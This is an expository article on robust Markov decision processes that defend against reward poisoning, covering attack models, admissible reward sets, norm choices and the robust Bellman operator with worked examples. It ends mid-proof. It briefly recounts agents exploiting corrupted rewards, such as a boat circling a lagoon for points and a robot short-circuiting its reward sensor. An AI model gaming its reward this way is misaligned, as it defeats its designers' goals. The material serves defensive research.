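# Robust Markov decision processes under reward poisoning: maximizing the worst case over possible true rewards

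## What is reward poisoning, and what does a maximin policy do about it?

Reward poisoning means deliberately changing the rewards that an artificial agent uses to plan or learn. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent is a program that receives a number, called a reward, after each action and adjusts its behavior to make the total as large as possible. The rewards are the agent's only description of its goal, so anyone who can change them can change what the agent does.

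Outsiders can often tamper with an agent's rewards. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* that many modern systems derive their rewards from human feedback or interaction data, which may be noisy or strategically manipulated. The attacker in their model watches the agent and changes its rewards before it receives them, to steer it toward a target policy, meaning the behavior the attacker wants. For models whose rewards and dynamics are linear in a set of features, they prove that the structure of some environments puts certain target policies out of reach unless the total size of the reward changes grows in proportion to the length of training, even when the learner has no defense.

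Everyday examples of reward poisoning include click fraud and fake reviews. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) use both as motivation in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, as do Di and Gu (2026) in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. Rewards can also be wrong without an attacker. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) recall an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets for a high observed reward while losing every race. They also imagine a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. A defense that prepares for the worst reward in some set works the same way whether an attacker or a faulty sensor caused the error.

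### Returns and occupancy measures

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent sees the state, picks an action, earns the reward and moves on. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state; if it does not change over time, it is stationary. The agent tries to maximize the discounted return

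$$J(\pi,r)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(s_t,a_t)\bigr].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-0.9)=10$.

One can compute the same return by asking how much time the policy spends where. The occupancy measure

$$d_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

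is the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares sum to 1. To get from one formula to the other, write the expected reward at step $t$ as a sum over all state-action pairs, each reward weighted by the probability of that pair at that step, and then add up over time before adding up over pairs. The result is

$$J(\pi,r)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\langle d_\pi,r\rangle .$$

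The return is therefore the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward, up to a constant. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives this with unscaled frequencies. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, use the scaled version. They also point out that every stationary policy has exactly one occupancy measure, and that dividing $d_\pi(s,a)$ by its total over actions in state $s$ recovers the policy wherever that total is positive.

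This formula is linear in $r$, so adding an error $e$ to the reward changes the return of a fixed policy by exactly $\langle d_\pi,e\rangle/(1-\gamma)$. An error on a state-action pair changes the return in proportion to the time the policy spends on that pair, so an error on a pair the policy never visits has no effect on its return.

Reward poisoning is simpler than other kinds of tampering because changing a reward does not alter the path of a fixed policy. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also considers attackers who change the environment's state, the agent's observation of it, or the action before the environment carries it out. A false observation makes the agent act on wrong information, and a swapped action sends the environment somewhere the agent did not choose. Uncertain transition probabilities, the main concern of the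 robust MDP literature, are a separate problem. The occupancy measure depends on them, so the return is not generally linear in them, and Grand-Clément needs stronger assumptions to reach comparable results.

### How a naive agent loses

Take an MDP with a single state that always returns to itself, two actions, and $\gamma=0.9$. The observed reward is 1 for action 1 and 0.8 for action 2. A stationary policy is now just a number $p$, the probability of action 1, and its occupancy measure is $(p,\,1-p)$. For rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ the return is

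$$J=10\,\bigl[p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_2\bigr],$$

which comes to $8+2p$ on the observed rewards. A naive agent, one that takes the observed rewards at face value, sets $p=1$ and expects 10.

If an attacker raised the reward of action 1 from 0.5 to 1, the true return is $8-3p$. The naive agent collects 5, whereas always taking action 2 would have earned 8. Inflating the reward by up to 0.2 does no harm, because action 1 is still at least as good as action 2. Each further 0.1 puts the agent's return one more unit below what action 2 would have earned. The agent cannot detect the attack from the observed rewards, because an unpoisoned environment with rewards 1 and 0.8 would look the same.

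Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, give a slightly larger example, a chain of four states in which the agent tries to move left or right. The reward is 0.5 in each of the two middle states and $-2.5$ and $-0.5$ at the two ends. The best policy heads for the middle and scores 0.34 per step on their scale, which is the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Their attacker wants the agent to go right everywhere, and makes the smallest change to the rewards that makes this policy optimal by a set margin. The agent then adopts this policy, which scores 0.11 on the poisoned rewards, more than the original best policy does, but $-0.42$ on the true rewards. They note that, in general, an undefended agent can do arbitrarily badly.

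### False feedback and altered pay

"Corrupted reward" can mean either that an adversary falsifies the rewards the agent sees, while the true rewards still determine how well it has done, or that the adversary changes the true rewards.

Banihashem and colleagues study false feedback, where an agent computes its policy from poisoned rewards but is scored on the true ones. Fake reviews fit this setting too, because a film site wants viewers to enjoy what it recommends and gains nothing from a bot's five stars. Gupta and colleagues likewise say that in click fraud and review fraud, the aim is to do well on the uncorrupted rewards. Di and Gu also measure performance on the uncorrupted rewards.

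McMahan and colleagues take the other view and count whatever reward the agent receives after the attack toward its value. Brekelmans and colleagues do the same, with an imagined adversary that modifies the reward function. *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty tasks by Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), separates the two cases. One module distorts the reward on its way to the agent, which still has to maximize the true reward, and another changes the environment's reward function itself.

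The distinction can matter a great deal for an agent that learns by trial and error. Consider a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options ("arms") and there are no states to track. Regret is how much less reward the learner earns than it would by always playing the best arm. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows that if the corruption totals $C$, regret on the true rewards and regret on the corrupted rewards differ by at most $2C$, because corruption can shift the best arm's total by at most $C$ and the learner's total by at most $C$.

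When the corruption $C$ is large, regret measured on the true rewards can differ greatly from regret measured on the corrupted ones. Gupta and colleagues describe two arms that pay 0 and 1, and an adversary who swaps the two rewards with probability one half at each step. The feedback carries no information about which arm is better, so every learner risks a regret on the true rewards that grows in proportion to the corruption. If the learner instead earns the swapped rewards, both arms pay one half on average, so its regret is small.

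### The maximin problem

A planning agent that distrusts its rewards can start by writing down which rewards it regards as possibly true. Call this admissible set $\mathcal{R}$. A maximin policy is one whose lowest return over the set is as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ J(\pi,r)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \langle d_\pi,r\rangle .$$

If the value of this problem is $V$, the maximin policy returns at least $V$ under every reward in $\mathcal{R}$, including the true reward if $\mathcal{R}$ contains it. No other policy can guarantee more from the same information. Banihashem and colleagues formulate their defense this way, with $\mathcal{R}$ holding the rewards that a cost-minimizing attacker would have turned into the observed ones. In the four-state chain, the resulting policy scores 0.03 on the true rewards, compared with $-0.42$ for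 the naive agent and 0.34 for the best policy an agent could choose if it knew the true rewards. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the same kind of problem for agents that maximize their long-run average reward.

The set of possible true rewards has to exclude something. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every true reward between 0 and 1 and every corruption is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The argument pairs each true reward function $r$ with its mirror image $1-r$ and picks a corruption for each so that the observed rewards are identical. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both. The robot, for example, cannot tell whether the shower reading is wrong or is the only correct one in the house. The agent's true rewards in the two worlds add up to a fixed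 total, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other.

The maximin problem can be read as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, after seeing it, picks the admissible reward under which that policy does worst. Grand-Clément describes robust MDPs with uncertain transitions as a zero-sum game, and the description carries over to rewards. McMahan and colleagues call their version a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The adversary knows the policy's action probabilities but not which action will be drawn next. This gives the agent a reason to randomize that it lacks in an ordinary MDP, where some deterministic policy is always optimal.

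Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions, like the one above, but with two admissible reward functions. Each gives a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the other, and they differ in which action gets the 1. An agent that always takes the same action has a worst-case return of 0, because the adversary can choose the reward function that gives that action 0. If the agent instead takes action 1 with probability $p$, its worst-case expected return at $\gamma=0.9$ is $10\min(p, 1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1/2$, where it equals 5.

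### Why one problem covers both kinds of corruption

False feedback and altered pay lead to the same maximin problem when the admissible set is a symmetric ball, that is, when it contains every reward within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the observed reward $\hat r$:

$$\mathcal{R}=\{\,r:\ \|r-\hat r\|\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

Under false feedback, the agent sees $\hat r$, which is the true reward plus an error $e$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ added by the attacker, so the true reward is $\hat r-e$. Under altered rewards, the agent knows the reward $\hat r$ that the environment would normally give, but the attacker changes it to $\hat r+e$. Since $-e$ and $e$ have the same size, the possible rewards in both cases form the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $\hat r$. Each policy therefore has the same worst-case value in both cases, so the same policy is best.

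The two problems differ when the adversary's possible changes to rewards are not symmetric. Suppose the adversary can only add to rewards, as click fraud adds clicks. If the additions are false feedback, the true rewards are at or below what the agent sees, so it has good reason to be cautious. If the agent actually receives the additions, the worst case is that the adversary adds nothing, and the agent can safely maximize $\hat r$.

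The ball is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, so an agent gains nothing in the worst case by observing its rewards and adapting. This removes another difference between an agent whose reward has changed, which can in principle adapt this way, and an agent with false feedback, which cannot. Adapting does help in Grand-Clément's example, where the set contains only two rewards and one step is enough to learn which of them holds. An agent that mixes evenly once and then stays with the rewarded action expects $0.5+9=9.5$ instead of 5. But if the set also contains the mixtures of those two rewards, the adversary can choose the one that gives one half for either action, which leaves the agent nothing to learn. Grand-Clément shows that for any closed, bounded, convex set of rewards, a stationary policy that ignores the rewards it receives does as well in the worst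 case as one that tracks them.

In the example with observed rewards 1 and 0.8, suppose the agent assumes that the reward for action 1 may be inflated by up to 0.5 and that the reward for action 2 is accurate. The worst case for a policy $p$ is the full inflation, with return $8-3p$, so the maximin policy always takes action 2 and guarantees a return of 8. If nobody tampered with the rewards, this policy collects 8 units where the naive agent would collect 10. If the attacker inflated the reward for action 2, which the agent's uncertainty set rules out, the guarantee no longer holds.

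## Which corruptions of the reward should count as possible?

A maximin policy is guaranteed its worst-case return only if the admissible set of reward functions contains the true reward. The defender must therefore define this set using what they know about the attacker, such as how many ratings it can fake or which sensors it cannot reach.

### From a limit on the attack to a set of rewards

If the defender knows that the attacker's error $e$ belongs to some set $E$, the true reward must be the observed reward minus one of those errors:

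$$\mathcal{R}=\{\hat r-e:\ e\in E\}.$$

If $E$ contains every error up to size $\alpha$, this is the ball of radius $\alpha$ around the observed reward described earlier.

If an attacker can change rewards more in one direction than the other, the defender's range of possible true rewards has to extend further in the opposite direction. Suppose a seller can raise any product's score by up to 0.5 but cannot lower it. An observed score of 0.9 then means a true score between 0.4 and 0.9. An agent that mistakenly added the corruption to the observed score, instead of subtracting it, would plan for true scores between 0.9 and 1.4. The worst of these is the observed score, so the agent would have no defense against the seller.

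For some attackers, the limit on how much they can change a reward depends on its true value. If an attacker can at most double a positive reward, the true reward could be as low as 0.4 when the observed reward is 0.8, but only as low as 0.1 when it is 0.2. The set of possible true rewards should include every reward function that the attacker could have turned into the observed one. Other knowledge can shrink this set. If rewards always lie between 0 and 1, for example, the defender can discard any reward function with values outside that range.

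### Rectangular and coupled sets

An admissible set $\mathcal{R}$ is state-rectangular if the adversary can choose the rewards at each state independently of the rewards at other states. It is then a product $\mathcal{R}=\prod_s\mathcal{R}_s$, where $\mathcal{R}_s$ holds the possible rewards for the actions at state $s$. A state-rectangular set is also state-action-rectangular if each $\mathcal{R}_s$ is itself a product of separate sets, one for each action. A set that is not state-rectangular is called coupled. The usual recursive computation over states relies on the product structure of state-rectangular sets.

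Grand-Clément gives a test for uncertain transition probabilities that works equally well for rewards. A set is state-rectangular exactly when combining any two members, by taking the values at some states from one and at the remaining states from the other, always produces another member. A total budget of 1 fails this test. The attacker could use the whole budget at state A or at state B, but combining the first attack's change at A with the second's change at B would require a budget of 2.

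The simplest state-action-rectangular set gives every reward its own interval:

$$\mathcal{R}=\{r:\ |r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)|\le\alpha_{s,a}\ \text{for all } s,a\}.$$

If each true reward can lie anywhere in its own interval, the set of possible rewards is a box with one dimension per state-action pair. This set describes an attacker who can corrupt every reward at once, each up to its own limit, or sensors with known tolerances. For every policy, the worst case is each reward at the bottom of its interval. If the intervals are all equally wide, every policy loses the same amount, so the agent gains no protection.

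A norm ball at each state lets the attacker trade off changes between actions:

$$\mathcal{R}=\{r:\ \|r(s,\cdot)-\hat r(s,\cdot)\|\le\alpha_s\ \text{for all } s\}.$$

With two actions and the Euclidean norm, the possible corruptions at each state form a disc, and the attacker picks a point in each disc separately. The set is state-rectangular but not state-action-rectangular, because a large change to one action's reward leaves less room to change the other's. This set would suit a website where a different moderator watches each page and notices if the ratings on that page change too much overall.

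An attacker with a single budget to spend anywhere calls for one ball over the whole reward table:

$$\mathcal{R}=\{r:\ \|r-\hat r\|\le\alpha\}.$$

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, study this set and suggest reading $\alpha$ as the attacker's budget. They call all such balls non-rectangular, which is true except when the norm measures the largest single change. In that case, the ball is a box of equal intervals and therefore state-action-rectangular. With the Euclidean norm or the total change, the rewards are coupled across state-action pairs.

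Replacing a coupled ball with a rectangular set can make the policy much more cautious. The smallest state-rectangular set that contains a Euclidean ball of radius $\alpha$ allows a change of size up to $\alpha$ at every state independently. With 100 states, an attacker who made the largest allowed change at every state would make a total change of Euclidean size $10\alpha$, ten times the real budget.

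Sometimes the defender can list the candidate reward functions, $\mathcal{R}=\{r_1,\dots,r_K\}$. Suppose one of three data suppliers has been bribed, but nobody knows which. The defender can leave out each supplier in turn and recompute the rewards, which gives three candidates. Such a list is usually coupled, because the identity of the bribed supplier determines the rewards at every state. It is state-rectangular only if it contains every combination of the rewards listed for the individual states.

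A polytope is a bounded set defined by linear inequalities, $\mathcal{R}=\{r:\ Ar\le b\}$, where the vector $r$ contains all the rewards. A defender can use one to combine different kinds of knowledge, for instance that one outcome is at least as good as another, or that the average score in a category has moved by no more than 0.1 since the last audit. If each inequality involves the rewards at only one state, the polytope is state-rectangular. Inequalities that link states usually make it coupled.

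In a small coupled example from Grand-Clément, a single number $t$ between 0 and 1 sets the rewards in two states. One action in the first state earns $1-t$, and one action in the second earns $2t-1$. Raising $t$ lowers the first reward and raises the second, so an adversary facing an agent that uses both actions has to trade one off against the other.

With a coupled set, the worst case also depends on whether the attacker's budget covers the whole attack or renews at every step. Consider an agent that alternates between two states, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a total budget of 1. An attacker who must fix the changes in advance does best to lower the reward of the starting state by 1, which reduces the agent's return by about 5.3. If the budget renews at each step, the attacker can lower the reward wherever the agent is, and the loss is 10. Gadot and colleagues write that a robust agent can deal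 with rewards that vary arbitrarily over time within the set. For a stationary policy, this is true of rectangular sets, but a coupled set can need a larger radius to cover such variation, as in this example.

### Largest change, total change or Euclidean size

The norm determines how an attacker can distribute changes across the rewards. With two rewards, the set of possible true rewards is a square around the observed rewards if the norm limits the largest single change, a diamond if it limits the total change, and a disc if it limits the Euclidean size of the change.

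Gadot and colleagues derive the worst reward function for each kind of limit. If the largest change is limited, the adversary lowers every reward by $\alpha$. If the total change is limited, it lowers only the reward for the state-action pair that the policy visits most, by the full amount allowed. If the Euclidean norm of the change is limited, it lowers each reward in proportion to how often the policy visits that state-action pair, by $\alpha\,d_\pi(s,a)/\|d_\pi\|_2$.

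Suppose a policy divides its discounted time among four state-action pairs in shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the attacker has $\alpha=1$. The loss per step is the loss in return multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

| What the limit applies to | Worst reductions in the four rewards | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean size | 0.83, 0.50, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.6 |
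| Total change | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |

A limit on the largest change fits an attacker who can alter every reward but must keep each change small to avoid notice. A limit on the total change fits an attacker who pays a fixed price per unit of change, such as a fee for each fake review. The Euclidean limit lies between these two and fits an attacker for whom large changes are disproportionately expensive. Gadot and colleagues note that their method also works for weighted norms, which can describe an attacker for whom some rewards are harder to alter than others.

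A radius chosen for one norm is not generally suitable for another. If each of 100 rewards in a table changes by 0.1, the largest change is 0.1, the Euclidean norm of the change is 1, and the total absolute change is 10.

### Why there has to be a limit

The impossibility result of Everitt and colleagues assumes that corruption can change the reward without restriction. It also assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the state and takes evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.

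The factor of one half in the regret bound comes from adding the agent's regrets in a world and its mirror image. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest total true reward that any policy can collect over $t$ steps in the original world. An agent that collects $G$ there collects $t-G$ in the mirror image, where the most any policy can collect is $t-m$. Its regrets in the two worlds are $M-G$ and $G-m$, which add to $M-m$, so at least one of them is at least $(M-m)/2$. Applying this to the world with the largest $M-m$ gives the bound.

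If every reward function with values between 0 and 1 is admissible, the maximin criterion cannot distinguish between policies. One of the admissible functions is zero everywhere, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0.

Everitt and colleagues consider assuming that the true and observed rewards differ by at most a small radius $\varepsilon$, but they point out that all of their motivating examples violate this assumption. In one, a boat circling in a lagoon receives a high observed reward when the true reward is zero. An interval wide enough to include that error would cover most of the range of possible rewards.

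Another approach limits the number of corrupt states. Some states are safe, meaning that the designers have ensured the rewards there are correct. At most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt, by any amount. The admissible set is coupled across states, because corrupting one state leaves one fewer corruption for the others. In the worst case for a fixed policy, the true reward is zero in the $q$ risky states that contribute most to the policy's observed return.

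Even under this limit, some sensible-looking agents do badly. Everitt and colleagues construct problems with $n$ risky states, at most two of them corrupt, in which the agent can move freely, stay in any state and find plenty of high rewards. A Bayesian agent that maximizes its expected true reward has a worst-case regret of $1-1/n$ per step in the long run, close to the maximum. The agent explores and then settles in one state. Its observations are also consistent with that state having the lowest true reward and a state that looked worst having a true reward of 1.

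Randomizing helps, because an agent without a single favorite is harder to trap. The authors' "quantilising" agent explores, picks a state at random from all those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. They assume that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the $|S|$ states clear this threshold. At most $q$ of them are corrupt, so the agent's average true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right).$$

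The best choice is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, which limits regret per step to $1-(1-\sqrt{q/|S|})^2$. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this limit is about 0.06. The simple version requires the agent to be able to stay in a good state, which real environments often do not allow. The paper also defines a more general version, but describes it as unsuitable for practical use.

Their other remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent that observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second can rule out only the case where both readings are wrong, which leaves three admissible reward functions. If the agent could also observe each state's reward from the other state, and the readings matched, it would know the true rewards, because both states would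 have to be corrupt to produce the same false reading.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if it can get from any state to any other and can observe each state's reward from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. When it relies on more than $2q$ states, it takes a majority vote of the observations. For example, their robot could ask a person in the kitchen about the value of standing in the shower. Ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting it, meets these conditions on observation only if there is no corruption.

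### Setting the radius

Data can help decide which corruptions to count as possible. If a set built from data has a 95% chance of containing the true reward, its maximin policy has at least a 95% chance of earning at least the worst-case return over the set. Grand-Clément sets this as an exercise for transition probabilities, and the same reasoning applies to rewards. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes the set as a way to control how confident one is in an estimated model.

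Confidence intervals do not account for an attacker. If each of 100 state-action pairs has 1,000 independent ratings between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, puts all 100 averages within about 0.065 of their expected values with 95% probability. An attacker who biases the ratings shifts those expected values, so collecting more biased ratings only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

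If the attacker can replace up to 50 ratings for each pair, every average can move by another $50/1000=0.05$, so a radius of 0.115 covers both kinds of error. If it can replace only 50 ratings in total, the changes it makes to the 100 averages add up to at most 0.05, which is a much tighter, coupled limit.

An audit can check such assumptions. If a defender carefully rechecks 59 randomly chosen rewards and finds every error below $\alpha$, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all rewards meet that limit. The poisoned rewards may still be among the rest, and an agent that maximizes reward will tend to find them. In Everitt and colleagues' examples, the corrupt states are precisely the ones the agent prefers. It therefore makes sense to audit the rewards that the planned policy relies on most, and to repeat the audit if the policy changes.

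A defender who knows the attacker's resources can also use them to set the radius, and one who knows the attacker's goals can narrow the set further, as in the defense by Banihashem and colleagues. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to keep its changes small. Gadot and colleagues mention earlier research on attacks in which this is a limit on the norm of the changes over the whole reward table, and they use the same kind of limit for defense. They leave inferring an unknown radius from the agent's experience to future work.

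If the radius is too small, the agent gets a false guarantee. In the one-state example with observed rewards of 1 and 0.8, the attacker had inflated the first by 0.5. An agent that allows for an inflation of only 0.1 still chooses action 1, expecting a return of at least 9, and gets 5. For any of the three norms, if the agent allows for a distance of $\alpha$ but the true reward is at distance $\alpha'$ from the observed one, the return can fall short of the guarantee by up to $(\alpha'-\alpha)/(1-\gamma)$, which here is $0.4\times10=4$.

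A radius that is too large makes the agent give up good options. If the real inflation were 0.1 and the agent allowed for 0.5, it would choose action 2 and earn 8, although action 1 would have earned 9.

The shape of the set affects how much harm such mistakes do. Gadot and colleagues compared a single Euclidean ball over the whole table with a ball of the same radius at every state. They drew 1,000 reward tables from a normal distribution with correlated errors, which the agent did not know about, and measured the agent's returns in the worst 5% of cases. The single ball gave better results and was less sensitive to the choice of radius. They attribute this to the per-state set, which covers the real uncertainty sooner as the radius grows but quickly becomes far too big. Because the test rewards were drawn at random, the experiment does not show how either set would perform against an attacker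 who deliberately picks the worst error.

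## How does the robust Bellman equation solve the problem?

After choosing an admissible set, a defender still has to find the maximin policy, and there are far too many policies to try them all. An MDP with 20 states and 4 actions has $4^{20}$ (about a trillion) deterministic stationary policies and infinitely many randomized ones. For state-rectangular sets, a recursion over states, adapted from the Bellman equation for ordinary MDPs, finds the maximin policy quickly.

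### The ordinary Bellman equation

The value $v_\pi(s)$ of a state is the discounted return that an agent following the policy $\pi$ can expect if it starts in $s$. Separating the first reward from everything that comes after it gives

$$v_\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_\pi(s')\Bigr].$$

This is a system of linear equations, one per state, with a single solution. If the agent takes the best action at every state instead of following a given policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

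$$v(s)=\max_a\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Bigr].$$

In the one-state example with rewards of 1 and 0.8 and $\gamma=0.9$, this becomes $v=\max(1,\,0.8)+0.9v$, so $v=10$.

The unknown values appear on both sides of the equation, so value iteration starts with any guess, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. Given the solution, a policy that takes a maximizing action at every state is optimal wherever the agent starts.

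The method works because the agent's choice at one state never restricts its choices at the others. A state-rectangular set gives the adversary the same freedom, and Grand-Clément attributes the good properties of rectangular robust MDPs to this symmetry.

### Splitting the adversary's problem by state

Suppose the agent has committed to a stationary policy $\pi$. Let $N_\pi(s,s')$ be the expected discounted number of visits to state $s'$ when the agent starts in $s$. The value of $s$ under a reward function $r$ is then

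$$v_{\pi,r}(s)=\sum_{s'}N_\pi(s,s')\sum_a\pi(a\mid s')\,r(s',a).$$

The adversary wants to make this sum small. None of the visit counts is negative, so under a state-rectangular set the adversary can minimize the inner sum at each state separately, by solving

$$\min_{r_s\in\mathcal{R}_s}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r_s(a).$$

Neither the visit counts nor the starting state appears in this small problem. Its solutions at the different states combine into one reward function, which belongs to $\mathcal{R}$ because the set is a product, and which is the worst one for $\pi$ from every starting state. The policy's worst-case values therefore satisfy the recursion

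$$v(s)=\min_{r_s\in\mathcal{R}_s}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Bigl[r_s(a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Bigr].$$

Grand-Clément derives the corresponding equation for uncertain transitions by treating the adversary as an agent in a second MDP with the same states. The adversary's actions at each state are the admissible transition probabilities there, and its rewards are the negatives of the first agent's. An adversary who controls transitions has to plan ahead, because its choice affects which state comes next. One who controls only rewards doesn't affect how the agent moves through the environment, so it can do as much damage as possible at each state.

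### The robust Bellman operator

The agent picks its action probabilities knowing that the adversary will respond to them. Adding this choice to the recursion gives the robust Bellman equation $v=Tv$, where the robust Bellman operator $T$ turns one list of state values into another:

$$Tv(s)=\max_{\pi_s}\ \min_{r_s\in\mathcal{R}_s}\ \sum_a\pi_s(a)\Bigl[r_s(a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Bigr].$$

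Here $\pi_s$ ranges over all probability distributions on the actions at state $s$.

If every reward has its own interval of radius $\alpha_{s,a}$, the worst case is again the bottom of each interval, and the operator becomes

$$Tv(s)=\max_a\Bigl[\hat r(s,a)-\alpha_{s,a}+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Bigr].$$

The robust Bellman operator is the ordinary Bellman operator with each reward lowered by its radius, so a defender can subtract the radii from the reward table and run any standard MDP solver on the result.

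A norm ball at each state requires one more step. Write the reward at state $s$ as the observed reward plus an error $e$ with $\|e\|\le\alpha_s$. The lowest value that $\sum_a\pi_s(a)e(a)$ can take is $-\alpha_s\|\pi_s\|_*$, where

$$\|x\|_*=\max_{\|y\|\le 1}\langle x,y\rangle$$

is the dual norm. If $q_v(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$ is the value of an action based on the observed reward, then

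$$Tv(s)=\max_{\pi_s}\Bigl[\sum_a\pi_s(a)\,q_v(s,a)-\alpha_s\|\pi_s\|_*\Bigr].$$

This penalty is the basis of the connection to regularization. Derman and colleagues derive it for the Euclidean norm, which is its own dual, and note that with other norms the penalty uses the dual norm. If the limit applies to the total change, the dual norm is the largest action probability. If it applies to the largest single change, the dual norm is the sum of the action probabilities, which is always 1, so the penalty is the same for every policy.

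For a Euclidean ball with a positive radius, the maximization has a simple solution. Start with a level $\lambda$ equal to the highest $q_v(s,a)$ and lower it until

$$\sum_a\max\bigl(q_v(s,a)-\lambda,\,0\bigr)^2=\alpha_s^2 .$$

The resulting level is $Tv(s)$. The best policy takes each action whose value is above this level with probability proportional to the difference, and never takes the others. The adversary's changes lower the value of every action the policy uses to exactly $\lambda$. If one of these actions were still better than the others, the agent would gain by taking it more often.

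### The two-action example

The one-state example shows how much the choice of set matters. The observed rewards are again 1 and 0.8, with $\gamma=0.9$, but now the second reward is also uncertain.

Suppose the first reward could be off by up to 0.5 and the second, independently, by up to 0.1. In the worst case, the rewards are 0.5 and 0.7. An agent that takes action 1 with probability $p$ then gets a return of $7-2p$, so the robust policy always takes action 2. This guarantees a return of 7.0, while the naive choice of action 1 guarantees 5.0.

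Now suppose the adversary can change both rewards as long as the Euclidean size of the change is at most 0.5. The worst-case return is

$$10\Bigl[0.8+0.2p-0.5\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}\Bigr].$$

Always taking action 1 guarantees 5.0 again, because the adversary spends its whole budget on that action. Always taking action 2 guarantees 3.0. The best mixture is found by solving $(1-\lambda)^2+(0.8-\lambda)^2=0.25$, which gives $\lambda\approx0.561$. The rewards of the two actions exceed $\lambda$ by 0.439 and 0.239, so the agent should take action 1 with probability $0.439/(0.439+0.239)\approx0.65$. This guarantees a return of about 5.61.

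The other two norms give different answers for the same radius of 0.5.

| Admissible set | Best probability of action 1 | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals, radii 0.5 and 0.1 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Largest single change at most 0.5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Euclidean size at most 0.5 | 0.65 | 5.61 |
| Total change at most 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

Always taking action 1 guarantees 5.0 under all four sets. Mixing the two actions helps when the adversary has to divide a budget between them. It helps most under the limit on total change, where each unit of change to one action's reward leaves one unit less for the other's.

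The radius also has to be large enough for mixing actions to help. With the Euclidean ball, the agent should always take action 1 if the radius is at most 0.2, the gap between the two observed rewards. At a radius of 1, it should take action 1 with probability $4/7$, which guarantees a return of 2, whereas always taking action 1 guarantees 0. In an MDP with several states, the relevant gap is between the values $q_v(s,a)$, which include future rewards. So if one action leads to a much better state, it can be best to always take it even when the immediate rewards are very uncertain.

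### Why repeated application converges

Robust value iteration starts with any list of values $v_0$ and computes $v_{k+1}=Tv_k$ until the values stop changing. It converges because each application of $T$ brings any two lists of values closer together.

To prove this, take two lists $v$ and $w$, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between them at any state. For any action probabilities $\pi_s$ and any rewards $r_s$,

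$$\sum_a\pi_s(a)\Bigl[r_s(a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\Bigr]\le\sum_a\pi_s(a)\Bigl[r_s(a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)w(s')\Bigr]+\gamma\delta,$$

because $v(s')\le w(s')+\delta$ at every state and the probabilities sum to 1. The extra term $\gamma\delta$ is a constant, so the inequality still holds after minimizing both sides over $r_s$ and then maximizing over $\pi_s$. This gives $Tv(s)\le Tw(s)+\gamma\delta$. The same argument with $v$ and $w$ exchanged gives the opposite bound, so

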